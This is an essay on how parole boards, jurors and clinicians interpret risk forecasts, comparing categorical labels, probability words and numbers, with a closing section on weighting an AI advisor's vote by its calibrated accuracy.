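The weight given to each kind of error can greatly change whom a tool flags. Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, built a tool for Philadelphia's probation department to forecast which people under its supervision would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Berk tested it on 30,000 past cases, the journalist Trey Popp reported in *The Pennsylvania Gazette* in 2017. The tool flagged 1,764 people, of whom 137 did face such charges, and it missed most of the other 185 or so who did. More than nine in ten of the people flagged were false alarms, because the department's administrators had decided that missing a future killer was ten times as bad as flagging somebody harmless.

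A reader who sees "high risk" next to a name would probably not guess that it meant a chance of about 8%. The label has some basis, because the rate among everybody in the test was about 1%. But it looks like a statement about what this person will probably do, when it actually expresses a comparison with other people and a judgment about how bad different mistakes would be.

When the department began using the tool, the ten-to-one ratio placed far more people in the high-risk group than the department's officers could supervise. The department then adopted a ratio of about 2.5 to one, which, Popp writes, reflected its budget more closely. In the formula above, that change moves the cut-off from 9% to 29%. Someone with an estimated risk of 20% would have moved from "high" to a lower category, although nothing about that person had changed.

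### A parole board that set its own costs

*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) is a rare study of how real decision-makers use labels of this kind. Pennsylvania's parole board began to receive the forecasts in the second half of 2012. Each forecast placed a prisoner in one of three classes: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or no arrest. According to a footnote in the journal version (Berk, 2017), board members themselves determined the cost ratios and decided which crimes counted as violent.

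The board, not a software company, decided how to weigh the errors, which answers part of the objection about values. But it did so once, in advance, and for all cases. Members who joined later would read "violent" without having taken part in that decision. The class also ranged from simple assault to murder, and members may think a likely fistfight and a likely killing call for different responses.

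Each forecast came with a second label for its reliability. The software, a *random forest*, consists of many decision trees that each vote for a class, and the forecast is the class with the most votes. The board saw "high" if that class had more than half the votes, "medium" if it had between 40% and 50%, and "low" if it had less. So a man could receive a forecast of violent arrest with 40% of the votes, when the other classes had 35% and 25%. Reliability meant how consistently the algorithm arrived at the same class despite its built-in randomness. A board member could easily have mistaken it for the chance that the man would be arrested.

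When the system was being introduced, some forecasts were not ready in time for the hearing, and Berk used those cases as a comparison group. They looked close to a random selection, except that a much smaller share of the prisoners were serving time for a violent crime (34%, compared with 54% of those with forecasts). He therefore analyzed prisoners serving time for violent crimes separately from the others. The release rates below are for prisoners at their first parole hearing whose forecasts had high reliability.

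| Forecast | Nonviolent conviction: board did not see forecast | Nonviolent conviction: board saw it | Violent conviction: board did not see forecast | Violent conviction: board saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |

The board didn't treat the label as an order, since it released about four in ten of the men who had the worst forecast at the highest level of reliability. It released more of the men with good forecasts, but the label can't explain most of that pattern, because the board had done the same when it hadn't seen the forecasts. Board members and the software were drawing on much the same records.

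Among prisoners with a nonviolent conviction, those with a forecast of violent arrest were released 15 percentage points less often when the board saw the forecast. This drop is hard to explain by saying that the label gave a warning the conviction had not, because the largest drop among medium-reliability forecasts, from 61% to 43%, was for men with a violent conviction. When reliability was low, release rates didn't differ significantly by forecast. The same was true when the board had no forecasts, so this isn't evidence that the board ignored weak ones.

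Overall, the board released 62% of these prisoners without forecasts and 58% with them. If the imbalance in violent convictions was the same in this group as in the full sample, it would account for about half of that four-point difference, since the board's release rate was about ten percentage points lower for violent offenders.

Berk thinks that the forecasts changed *which* prisoners the board released. He fitted a model to the decisions that the board made with forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 prisoners whom the board had judged without them. The model predicted that, with forecasts, the board would have refused 17% of those it released and released 48% of those it refused. Berk warns against taking these figures literally. The predicted reversals make up about 29% of all the decisions, and the model mispredicted about 30% of the board's decisions, so the reversals could all be model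 errors.

Berk and Fink (2016), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, made a better comparison by fitting one model to decisions made with forecasts and another to decisions made without them, then comparing their predictions for the same prisoners. The predictions differed in about 13% of first hearings. Some of these differences would also have arisen by chance, because two models fitted to different cases never agree perfectly, but 13% is a more believable estimate of how many decisions changed.

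Re-arrests fell after the board began receiving the forecasts. Among prisoners released at a first hearing, the odds of a violent arrest under supervision, relative to no arrest, fell by 34%, and the odds of a nonviolent one by 19%. Berk and Fink found no statistically reliable change in the other three groups of prisoners. The estimate for violent arrests rose in one of those groups, people who had already failed on parole. With all groups combined, the reductions were 34% and 9%. These comparisons are based on hearing dates, so anything else that changed in Pennsylvania around the end of 2012 could have contributed. The board's members had also had many discussions about risk and how to use the forecasts, and Berk acknowledges that this education may have mattered as much as the labels.

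Every board member who saw a forecast saw a class, so we don't know what they would have done with a percentage. Berk analyzed recorded decisions and not what members told one another, so we also don't know whether the labels shortened or changed any discussion.

### The case for labels

A label has advantages that the calculations above leave out. Members can read it at a glance and will all remember the same word an hour later. An institution can also base an action on the label alone. In 2007 Philadelphia's department took about 1,600 people whom Berk's tool had classed as low risk and randomly assigned them to ordinary supervision or a much lighter kind, with 400 people per officer instead of 150. Popp reports no meaningful difference in reoffending over the next year.

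The more serious argument is that the psychologist in the example is unrealistic, because she converts percentages to odds and multiplies. If real people misuse precise estimates, or stop thinking when they see a confident one, a coarser message could lead to better decisions.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show how to settle this for a given task. They measure a single curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI estimate of *x*. They call the curve a *sufficient statistic* because, under an assumption discussed below, it is all a designer needs to know about human behavior to choose what to reveal. Biases, effort and private information matter only through their effect on *V*.

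Whether people do better with a label or with exact estimates depends on the shape of the curve that relates the estimate they see to how often they are right. Suppose half the cases have an estimate of 0.5 and half 0.9, and one label covers both, so that people who see the label know only that the average is 0.7. If people are right 65% of the time at 0.5, 70% at 0.7 and 85% at 0.9, they will be right 75% of the time on average with exact estimates and 70% with the label. Exact estimates do at least as well as the label whenever the curve is convex (bends upward), because the average of two points on such a curve is at least as high as the curve between them. But if an estimate of 0.9 makes people careless, so that they are right only 70% of the time when they see it, the average for exact estimates falls to 67.5%, and the label is better.

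For someone who updates correctly on independent evidence, as the psychologist does, the curve is always convex, because more information can't hurt a person who uses it properly. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether it is convex for ordinary people by having online participants work alone, judging statements true or false one at a time. Participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and could look things up. The curve was approximately convex, so showing the exact estimate was best among designs in which people made every decision.

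A simpler "stoplight" design, with only three possible messages, did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. People given no AI estimate did significantly worse. Participants gave their own evidence too much weight, and people who underuse a precise estimate lose less when a designer makes it coarser. To avoid effects of wording, the researchers expressed every message as a probability, so participants in the stoplight condition saw the average for the class rather than a color or word. The experiment supports using few classes if each comes with its number, but it did not test bare labels like "high".

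Agarwal and colleagues also discuss a case in which two classes beat full disclosure. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) studied a task in which people had no information that the AI lacked, and found that a binary signal, in effect a recommendation, worked best. In such a task, people have nothing to combine with the AI's estimate, and letting the AI decide alone would work better still. The choice between two classes and full disclosure therefore depends a lot on whether the panel knows anything that the AI doesn't, as a parole panel with a letter and a treatment record does.

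The best design also depends on the designer's aim. When Agarwal and colleagues used the same data to find the design that would make people follow the AI most often, the answer changed from full disclosure to a binary signal. An organization that judges its AI advisor by how often panels agree with it would therefore tend to choose labels, even where labels made decisions worse.

Better AI has since changed the results for fact-checking. In the August 2026 version of their paper, the researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best design would still pass a substantial share of statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI judge them all. That estimate is about facts anyone can look up, and somebody would still need to decide how much each kind of error matters when setting a cut-off for parole.

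### What jurors do with the word and the number

The sufficient-statistic method assumes that only the probability behind a message matters, not its wording. Experiments on violence risk, most of which used advice from human experts, show that this assumption often fails. They are also the best evidence that a number can fail to influence people.

In *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018) gave mock jurors a simulated hearing on whether to commit a man as a sexually violent predator, which means confining him because of what he might do. An expert reported his result on the Static-99R, a widely used scale for the risk of sexual reoffending. The result was at one of four risk levels and was given either as a verbal category or as numbers. Jurors who received the category chose commitment more often at higher risk levels, but the level had no detectable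 relation to the verdict among jurors who received the numbers.

If the purpose of a risk assessment is to make decisions depend on risk, it worked when given as a label but not as a number. However, the jurors missed some of the information in the labels, because they didn't distinguish well between the four levels and seemed to sort them into "low" and "high". Adding categories to make up for the information a label leaves out may not help, because readers may merge them.

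An earlier experiment by Jorge Varela and colleagues, which Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarizes, suggests why numbers have so little effect. The participants were 211 people who had reported for jury duty. Each read about a sex offender with a Static-99R score of 1 or 6, in one of three forms:

| Form | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
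| Category | "Low" | "High" |
| Relative risk | Three fourths the rate of the typical sex offender | 2.91 times the rate of the typical sex offender |
| Recidivism rate | 9.4% rearrested for a sexual offense within five years | 31.2% rearrested for a sexual offense within five years |

Participants rated the high scorer as significantly more dangerous than the low scorer only when they read the category. When they read the recidivism rates, their ratings of the two barely differed. Whatever they had read, 95% said the man would commit a new sex offense within five years. To a person who already believes that, 9.4% and 31.2% are both surprisingly low and easy to disregard. Some participants also misread the statistics. Of those who had just read that the man's rate was three-quarters of the typical offender's, almost 80% said he was *more* likely than other offenders to reoffend.

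Whether the label improved people's judgments is less clear. "High" moved them in the right direction relative to "low", but the man they rated as most dangerous belonged to a group in which fewer than one in three (31.2%) were rearrested. That rate came from a sample of especially risky offenders. In the routine sample, which is appropriate for most evaluations according to the scale's workbook, the rate for a score of 6 is 14.7%. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for confinement is 25%, so a man with a 31.2% risk would be confined and one with a 14.7% risk would be released. A juror who reads "high" can't tell which rate applies. Varela and colleagues warn that an expert who uses categories may implicitly recommend what the court should do instead of describing the risk. That could be why the category had an effect.

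The label "low" did little to reassure participants. Those who read about the low score tended to rate the result as unimportant and hard to understand, especially when it was given as a category or a relative risk. On a parole panel, a "low" label would therefore help a prisoner much less than a "high" label would hurt him. However, these participants were laypeople who knew only a short case description, and experienced board members may be less inclined to dismiss a low score.

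*Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which numbers worked better. It varied how an expert described a hypothetical defendant's risk to 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Participants who were told only that he was a "medium risk", or only what treatment he needed, severely overestimated how likely he was to be violent. Those who were given a numerical estimate of recidivism were less inaccurate. Adding visual aids or examples of base rates to the number made no difference.

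The form of the testimony had no effect on sentencing or release decisions in that experiment. This may be compatible with the results of Krauss and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. They found that verdicts changed with the level of risk in one format but not in the other, and comparing formats at a single level, such as "medium", cannot reveal that pattern. People's estimates of risk may also shift a good deal without crossing the point at which they would decide differently. Either way, a panel that gets the probability wrong could still reach the same decision, and a researcher who measures only perceived risk can overstate how much the form matters.

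### Experts and their own labels

Experts can disagree about what the labels mean, even though they are often the ones who write them. In *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) gave 60 forensic clinicians a questionnaire. The clinicians disagreed about what the terms meant, as people also do about everyday words such as "likely". Their verbal estimates for one group of violent offenders also depended on which other group they compared it with. A panel that hears ten cases in a morning might likewise read "high" differently after three murderers than after three shoplifters.

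Adding a verbal term to a numerical probability had no effect on the clinicians' hypothetical decisions. Together with the results from jurors, this might mean that a label has the most influence when it stands alone. If so, printing "high (62%)" would be fairly harmless, and the number might prevent some of the overestimates that Batastini and colleagues saw. But the clinicians were used to reading risk figures, and a lay panel shown both might well read the word and skip the number.

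The way a number is written also affects how experts respond to it. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), 409 members of a professional academy for psychiatry and law responded by mail to case summaries of psychiatric patients. They estimated how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge, and rated the patient as high, medium or low risk. The clinicians gave lower estimates when the answer scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities, and when they answered in frequencies ("out of 100") rather than probabilities. Yet at any given level of likelihood, they rated the patient as a higher risk if they had used the frequency scale.

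The response scale can affect a cut-off chosen by asking experts which probabilities count as "high". Two groups of clinicians could agree that a patient has a 20% chance of violence but put him in different categories because they had marked that probability on different scales.

Clinicians who received a frequency from someone else also perceived much more risk than those who received a comparable probability. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to imagination, since "20 out of 100 patients" makes people picture 20 patients doing something violent, and "20% likely" evokes no particular image. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, tested that explanation by varying both the numerical format and how vividly the text described the violence. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both led to more cautious decisions about patients, but only among psychologists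 who worked in forensic facilities, and it isn't obvious why. Members of the same panel could therefore respond differently to the same phrase, and a number isn't necessarily neutral just because it avoids words like "high".

### What happens when jurors discuss it

All the results in the last two subsections come from individual judgments. Group discussion could correct a misread number if one member explained that three fourths of the typical rate is below it. Discussion could also increase a label's influence, since "high risk" is easier to repeat in an argument than a percentage with a comparison group.

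Some related evidence comes from studies of whether jurors give more weight to an expert's personal opinion (*clinical* testimony) or to the result of a statistical formula (*actuarial* testimony). Krauss and Lee (2003), among others, found that jurors in simulated death penalty cases were influenced more by clinical testimony, even though it was less scientific. Krauss, Lieberman and Olson (2004), in *The effects of rational and experiential information processing of expert testimony*, found that this preference depends on how jurors approach the task. Of their 163 mock jurors, those directed to think analytically gave more weight to the actuarial testimony, while those directed to rely on feeling and experience gave more weight to the clinical. Having to justify themselves to one another might push members of a panel toward the analytical approach, but the experiment didn't test that.

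In *Information Processing, Psychopathy, and Juror Decision Making in a Capital Murder Case* (Cox, 2014), mock jurors read about and deliberated on a murder case in which opposing experts disagreed about the defendant, one offering clinical opinion and the other an actuarial result. The type of testimony had no significant influence on jurors' verdicts or on how dangerous they thought the defendant was. That may be because every juror read both types and so had a competing expert to consider.

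Some of the jurors then discussed the case in a group and rated the defendant again. Those who had heard a clinician call him a psychopath rated him as significantly more psychopathic after the discussion. "Psychopath" is also a categorical label, and in this case discussion strengthened its effect. But Cox varied whether the expert's claim had a clinical or actuarial basis and did not compare the label with a number, so we can't tell whether a group would have been more likely to discount a percentage after discussion.

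## Probability words: hidden disagreement and implied advice

A probability word such as "likely" has no fixed cut-off, so each panel member supplies a meaning, usually without noticing. Somebody had to choose a cut-off for a label such as "high risk", so the panel can ask what it is.

Suppose the AI advisor tells the parole panel that the man "is likely to reoffend". The psychologist takes this to mean about 55%, and the chair takes it to mean about 90%. Both consider a mistaken release and a mistaken refusal equally bad, so on this evidence alone both would refuse release without discovering that they understood "likely" differently. Then they read the employer's letter and the treatment record, and agree that the two together have a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The psychologist's estimate falls to 29% and the chair's to 75%, so only the psychologist now favors release.

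They agree exactly on how much the treatment record matters, but they will probably argue about it because they were discussing it when their views diverged. They actually disagree about the meaning of a word in the AI's advice, and this is less likely to come up than the scattered facts in a hidden profile. A member who knows something about the man may well mention it, but she has no reason to say what she means by "likely" unless she suspects the others mean something else. People seem to be bad at suspecting this. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, cite evidence that people's sense of whether they have understood each other is unrelated to whether they have.

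### How far apart readers are

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, to interpret sentences from US intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. Their best estimates averaged 73% for "likely", with a standard deviation of 13 points, and 29% for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 21 points.

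If such readings follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest on a three-member panel will be about 22 points apart on average for "likely" and 35 points apart for "unlikely". A gap as wide as the one between the psychologist and the chair would occur on about one panel in seven for "likely" but would be ordinary for "unlikely". A prisoner the AI calls "unlikely to reoffend" may therefore get a less consistent hearing than one it calls "likely to reoffend". These figures include participants who saw a numerical definition next to the word, so people who see only the word presumably differ more.

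Experts also differ in how they interpret probability words. According to Dhami and Mandel, "possible" covers a span of 63 percentage points for some physicians, and patients take probability words to mean a greater risk than clinicians do. Forensic clinicians disagree about risk terms, as the previous section described. Wintle and colleagues note that weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, vary as much as other people when the context changes.

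An AI advisor can also interpret probability words differently from the people it advises. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the meanings that 19 large language models assigned to 11 probability expressions with a benchmark from 20 studies of people. The models tended to give the expressions higher probabilities than people do, and "possible" varied most. If a model also chooses its words by these meanings, readers will tend to underestimate the probabilities it is reporting. For example, if "likely" means 80% to a model and 70% to a reader, the model will use a weaker word for 70%, and the reader will take that word to mean less than 70%. But the researchers tested how models interpret these words, and a model might use them differently when it writes.

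### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the CIA was planning to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. In a February memorandum to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The invasion failed at the Bay of Pigs that April. Accounts often say that "fair chance" meant odds of three to one against. The memorandum contains no number, so a reader could have taken the phrase to mean 25% or 60%.

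The phrase also left out a condition. The Joint Chiefs thought the landing would probably succeed, but that ultimate success would depend on a sizable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Without either, they expected the Cuban army to eventually overcome the beachhead. Suppose, using invented figures, that the plan had a 60% chance of success with such support and a 5% chance without it. A reader who thought the support 80% likely to appear would put the overall chance at 49%, and a reader who thought it 20% likely would put it at 16%. Both could have accepted "a fair chance" without further discussion. A bare "30%" would also have left out the condition, although it might have prompted somebody to ask where the figure came from.

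The phrase was only one of several sources of misunderstanding. According to an article on the CIA's website, the historian Piero Gleijeses argues that the White House and the agency assumed they understood each other about Cuba, while each had a different misconception about how the invasion would end. The Kennedy administration believed that the exiles could escape destruction by disappearing into the countryside and fighting as guerrillas. The case is good evidence that experienced officials can pass a vague phrase to one another even when the stakes are high, but it gives little reason to think that a number would have stopped the invasion.

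### Official scales and numbers in brackets

Intelligence agencies now try to prevent such confusion by defining their probability words. US agencies follow a standard called Intelligence Community Directive 203, and NATO has its own scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also has one.

| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Word for a 62% chance |
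|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | 20–45% | 55–80% | "Likely" |
| NATO | 10–40% | 60–90% | "Likely" |
| IPCC | Below 33% | Above 66% | "More likely than not" |

Defining a probability word gives it cut-offs, which makes it more like a categorical label. But readers benefit only if they use the definition, and Wintle and colleagues found that they often don't. The researchers randomly gave participants the words alone, a link to the US scale, a definition that appeared when they hovered over the word, or the numerical range in brackets after the word. They scored each participant's range by dividing its overlap with the official range by the total span of the two ranges. A reader who thought "very unlikely" meant 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, would share 10 points out of 19 and score 53%.

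The average overlap was 32% with the words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the hovering definition and 66% with the brackets. Only 47% of the people who had a link opened it, and they did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. A glossary in an AI advisor's manual will probably help a panel only a little.

A forecast that gives a numerical range may not need a probability word as well. In an online experiment published in 2021, 1,202 people in Canada and the United States looked at NATO's scale and then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or would die. The forecast contained a word, the corresponding range, or both. Among participants who saw only a word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, although they had seen the scale moments before. Participants who saw the word with its range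 came much closer to the official meaning, and those who saw the range alone did equally well.

Some people who answered 50% probably meant "I don't know". About 11% of the people who saw only a word answered 50% with no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other two conditions. The researchers suspect that these people can't translate such words into numbers at all, a difficulty that was unrelated to their numerical skill. When the researchers excluded everyone who had answered 50%, the difference between words and ranges shrank considerably, but estimates were still less extreme for words than for ranges.

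Adding a word to a number can also do harm. Dhami and Mandel describe a study of the European Medicines Agency's recommended format, which is a word such as "common" followed by a frequency. The format led people to overestimate the side effects of a cancer treatment more than the frequency alone did. Dhami and Mandel also report that forecasters who write "unlikely, 20%" lose more credibility after a mistake than those who put the number first.

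A bracketed range can also mislead, because it defines the probability word but looks like an interval for the case at hand. A panel that reads "likely (55–80%)" may conclude that the AI can't narrow the man's risk any further, even if the AI's estimate is 62% with an interval from 61% to 63%.

All of these experiments tested individuals. In a discussion, one member could correct another's reading of "unlikely", but only if they noticed that their readings differed.

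### The advice inside a word

Even if every member attached the same number to a phrase, the phrase could still push them toward a decision. "There is some chance that he will reoffend" and "he is unlikely to reoffend" can both describe a 30% risk. The first draws attention to the possibility that he will commit a new crime, so it sounds like a reason to keep him in prison. The second draws attention to the possibility that he won't, so it sounds like a reason to release him. Researchers call this property *directionality*, and they call the first kind of phrase positive and the second negative.

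The choice of phrase can have a large effect on decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had assigned the two phrases the same probabilities, so an official scale would not have removed the difference. Scales can even add to the problem, since they typically express low probabilities with negative words such as "unlikely". Some researchers have proposed using only positive phrases, but Dhami and Mandel point out that positive phrases bias decisions too. When people read about the risk of a climate-related disaster in positive phrases, they took more precautions and had more false alarms. A parole panel that always read about "some chance" of a new crime might likewise refuse parole to more prisoners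 who would not have reoffended.

Two experiments published in 2019 compared the advice that people infer from words and from numbers. Participants read that a financial advisor had called a stock "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had given a low or high numerical chance that it would. In the second experiment, 601 people rated how clearly the forecast communicated a probability and a recommendation. Those who read "unlikely" found it clearer as a recommendation than as a probability, while those who read "about a 25% chance" found it clearer as a probability. For the high forecasts, "likely" and "about a 75% chance" were equally clear as recommendations.

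On average, participants translated "unlikely" as 48%, close to even odds, but they took it as fairly clear advice not to buy. The word apparently conveyed what to do but not how probable the event was. A panel could treat such a word as a verdict, and members might then feel they had to justify disagreeing with it, even though the AI had only made a forecast.

The implied advice also affected how much people trusted the advisor afterward. Participants judged the advisor who had said "unlikely" more harshly than the one who had given a low number if the stock rose, and more favorably if it didn't. Credibility depended on whether the implied recommendation had turned out well, and once the researchers took this into account, the numerical accuracy of the forecast made no difference. This could mislead a panel that sees results. If a calibrated AI says "unlikely to reoffend" about men with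 a 25% risk, one in four of them will reoffend, and each will look like bad advice.

The researchers recommend that organizations such as intelligence agencies keep forecasts separate from advice. These organizations would give the forecast as a number and, if a policymaker asks for a recommendation, state it openly with their reasons. A number isn't perfectly neutral, because "a 25% chance that he will reoffend" still describes the chance of a crime rather than the chance of no crime. But it leaves the panel more room to decide what the risk implies.

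Even if the AI gives a number, directionality enters the discussion because members will restate the number in their own words. Given "30%", a member who favors refusal can say that there is a real chance of another burglary, and a member who favors release can reply that another burglary is unlikely. Both statements are faithful to the AI's estimate, so the two members could keep correcting each other without disagreeing about any fact. Repeating the AI's word may also matter, since people who read two "likely" forecasts tend to treat the event as very likely.

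### Varying the words in a simulated discussion

It is hard to test how members' wording affects a discussion, because real members choose their own words. In *Influences of Language Expressions in Group Decision Making*, Hayashi and Shimojo (2025) therefore put each participant in a group with six scripted chat agents. The experiment measured how individuals respond to a simulated group.

The researchers recruited 440 participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and asked them to imagine that they worked for a secure company and had an offer from a riskier one. Participants chose the lowest chance of success, from 10% to 100%, at which they would take the new job. They then exchanged messages with the agents over five turns, saw a "group decision" of 20%, 50% or 80%, and chose again. Depending on the group, the agents used positive phrases, negative phrases or numbers. For example,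 an agent whose answer was 20% could say that there was "a tiny hope" of success, that success was "almost impossible", or that the chance was 20%.

Participants' thresholds moved upward after a group decision of 80%, compared with one of 50% or 20%. They also differed significantly between the 50% and 20% decisions. Hayashi and Shimojo had also predicted that positive phrases would persuade people more than negative ones, but the main analysis didn't support this.

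They then split participants at the median by how human-like they had found the agents. Among those who found them more human-like, positive phrases lowered thresholds more than negative phrases or numbers did, but only when the group decision was 20%. The other participants showed no similar pattern.

This is weak evidence. The effect appeared in only one of three group decisions, and only in one half of the sample, after the main analysis had found no effect. Participants rated the agents after the discussion, so the agents' wording could have influenced which half each participant was placed in. The published statistics for the key result are also inconsistent. The reported *F* of 7.5 would be much stronger evidence than the reported *p* of 0.04, which corresponds to an *F* of about 2.5.

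The task makes the agents' wording hard to interpret. Their sentences described how likely the new job was to work out, while participants were choosing how likely it would *have* to be. Someone told that the move has "a tiny hope" of success may feel encouraged to gamble or may decide to stay put. A parole panel that reads "likely to reoffend" doesn't face that ambiguity. Its members can also question one another's reasons, which these participants couldn't usefully do with scripted agents. The experiment shows that people move toward a simulated group's answer, but not whether the choice between words and numbers changes how a real panel deliberates.

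### When vague words help

*Vagueness, Ambiguity, and the Cost of Mutual Understanding* (Erev, Wallsten and Neal, 1991) argues that a group sometimes does better when its members interpret a message differently. If every commuter acts on the same precise forecast, they may all drive at the same time and cause a traffic jam. A vague forecast would spread them out because they would interpret it differently. The case against probability words depends on the opposite assumption, that a group does best when everyone understands a message in the same way.

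*Learning to communicate risk information in groups* (Ting and Wallsten, 2008) describes and extends the experiment that tested this idea. Real groups of students sat around a table. In each round, one student served as forecaster and privately saw a spinner with three colored sectors. The forecaster called out an estimate for each color, choosing from four numbers and four phrases, and two other students each bet on a color without seeing the other's choice. Students earned money when their own color came up. In some groups, the members also shared a bonus when both bettors were right, and in others when at least one was.

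The best choice of words depends on the bonus. Suppose the spinner is 52% blue, 35% red and 13% yellow. If the forecaster gives numbers, both bettors will choose blue, and both will be right on 52% of spins and wrong on the rest. If the forecaster says "as often as not" for blue and "sometimes" for red, the bettors may choose different colors. If one picks blue and the other red, one of them will be right on 87% of spins, but never both.

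Over ten rounds of turns, forecasters learned to use numbers more often when both bettors had to be right and less often when one was enough, as Erev and colleagues had found. When both had to be right, the use of numbers grew more than twice as fast in groups of three as in groups of five or six. In a second experiment, with 39 groups of three, forecasters in that condition learned faster when only they could see what the group had won on their turns. Ting and Wallsten suggest that the presence of other people makes forecasters anxious and slows their learning.

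A parole panel has little use for this kind of vagueness. It makes one decision about each prisoner, so it can't hedge by having one member release him while another refuses. The argument for vagueness fits a research department better, because several teams can follow different leads and only one needs to succeed.

Vague advice could still help a panel by keeping its members from agreeing too soon, since groups that begin with different preferences discuss more of the facts. But the disagreements that helped groups in the hidden-profile experiments gave members a reason to examine the candidates. If the psychologist and the chair disagree only because they interpret "likely" differently, their disagreement contains no information about the prisoner. It might start a useful argument anyway, but the spinner experiments didn't test this, because the bettors chose separately and never had to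 agree.

The case for using words is stronger when people describe how sure they are of their own judgments. *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2026) compared phrases such as "very likely" with percentages as ways to state confidence in a perceptual judgment. The phrases people chose distinguished their correct judgments from their incorrect ones more reliably than the percentages did.

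That advantage didn't carry over to a task for two people. Participants saw a partner's choice and stated confidence and could then revise their own answer. They revised equally well whether the confidence was given in words or numbers. Perhaps partners lost some of the extra information because they interpreted the phrases differently, which would fit the findings on "likely" and "unlikely". Still, words did no worse than numbers, so they can be just as useful for deciding whom to believe, even though they cause confusion in surveys.

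Evidence from eyewitnesses suggests that words and numbers can complement each other. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison Between Numeric Confidence Ratings and Verbal Confidence Statements*, found that witnesses' own words contained information about the accuracy of an identification that their numerical ratings did not. They recommend that investigators collect both. A panel could do the same by having each member write down a number and a sentence before the discussion.

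None of this is a reason for an AI advisor to replace a calculated 62% with "likely". People may express a feeling of certainty more faithfully in words because they don't start with a number. The advisor has already calculated one, so replacing it with a word discards information.

When people talk freely, they rarely use numbers. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (2012) describes conversations in which pairs had to agree on what they had seen. A pair started using a numerical confidence scale in only one of 30 sessions. In the other sessions, partners used phrases such as "I was not so sure", copied each other's expressions and gradually settled on a small common set. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026), pairs whose confidence expressions became more alike also gained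 more accuracy from working together. The similarity may have helped them compare their confidence, or it may just have been a sign that they were already cooperating well.

A parole board that sits together for years has much more time to develop a shared vocabulary in this way than a jury that meets for a single trial. Even the board's vocabulary wouldn't cover the AI's "likely" unless members also learned how often the men it described as likely to reoffend did so.

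## Numerical probabilities: how groups weigh and combine them

A figure such as "62%" gives two people the same starting point, whereas they often interpret "likely" as different probabilities. A number also lets a panel calculate how much weight to give the AI's opinion relative to its members' opinions, which it can't do with only a label or word.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Suppose two members of the parole panel think a man will not reoffend, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The third thinks he will and has a 60% chance of being right. The AI agrees with her. If the panel considers a mistaken release and a mistaken refusal equally bad, it has two votes for release and two against.

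*Confidence-weighted voting* breaks the tie by giving each voter the weight

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the chance that the voter is right. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The panel adds up the weights on each side and follows the heavier side.

| | AI has a 55% chance of being right | AI has a 90% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| For release: two members at 70% | 0.847 + 0.847 = 1.69 | 0.847 + 0.847 = 1.69 |
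| Against: one member at 60%, and the AI | 0.405 + 0.201 = 0.61 | 0.405 + 2.197 = 2.60 |
| Result | Release, with a 75% chance of being right | Refusal, with a 71% chance of being right |

The logarithm just turns multiplication into addition. In the first column, the odds for release are 7/3 × 7/3, or 5.44, and the odds against are 1.5 × 1.22, or 1.83. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 3 to 1 for release, or a probability of about 75%.

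The AI's vote decides the case once the AI's chance of being right passes about 78%. A panel that reads only "will reoffend" can't know whether that chance is above 78%, so it can't tell whether the advice should decide the case or count for little.

The rule also produces a probability, which matters if one error is worse than the other. In the first column the man still has a 25.2% chance of reoffending. A panel that considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm would set its cut-off at 25%, so it would narrowly refuse him.

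### What the weights assume

The rule is optimal if the voters' errors are independent, their stated chances are calibrated (they match how often the voters are right), and the two outcomes were equally likely before anyone looked at the case. Parole panels will often violate all three assumptions.

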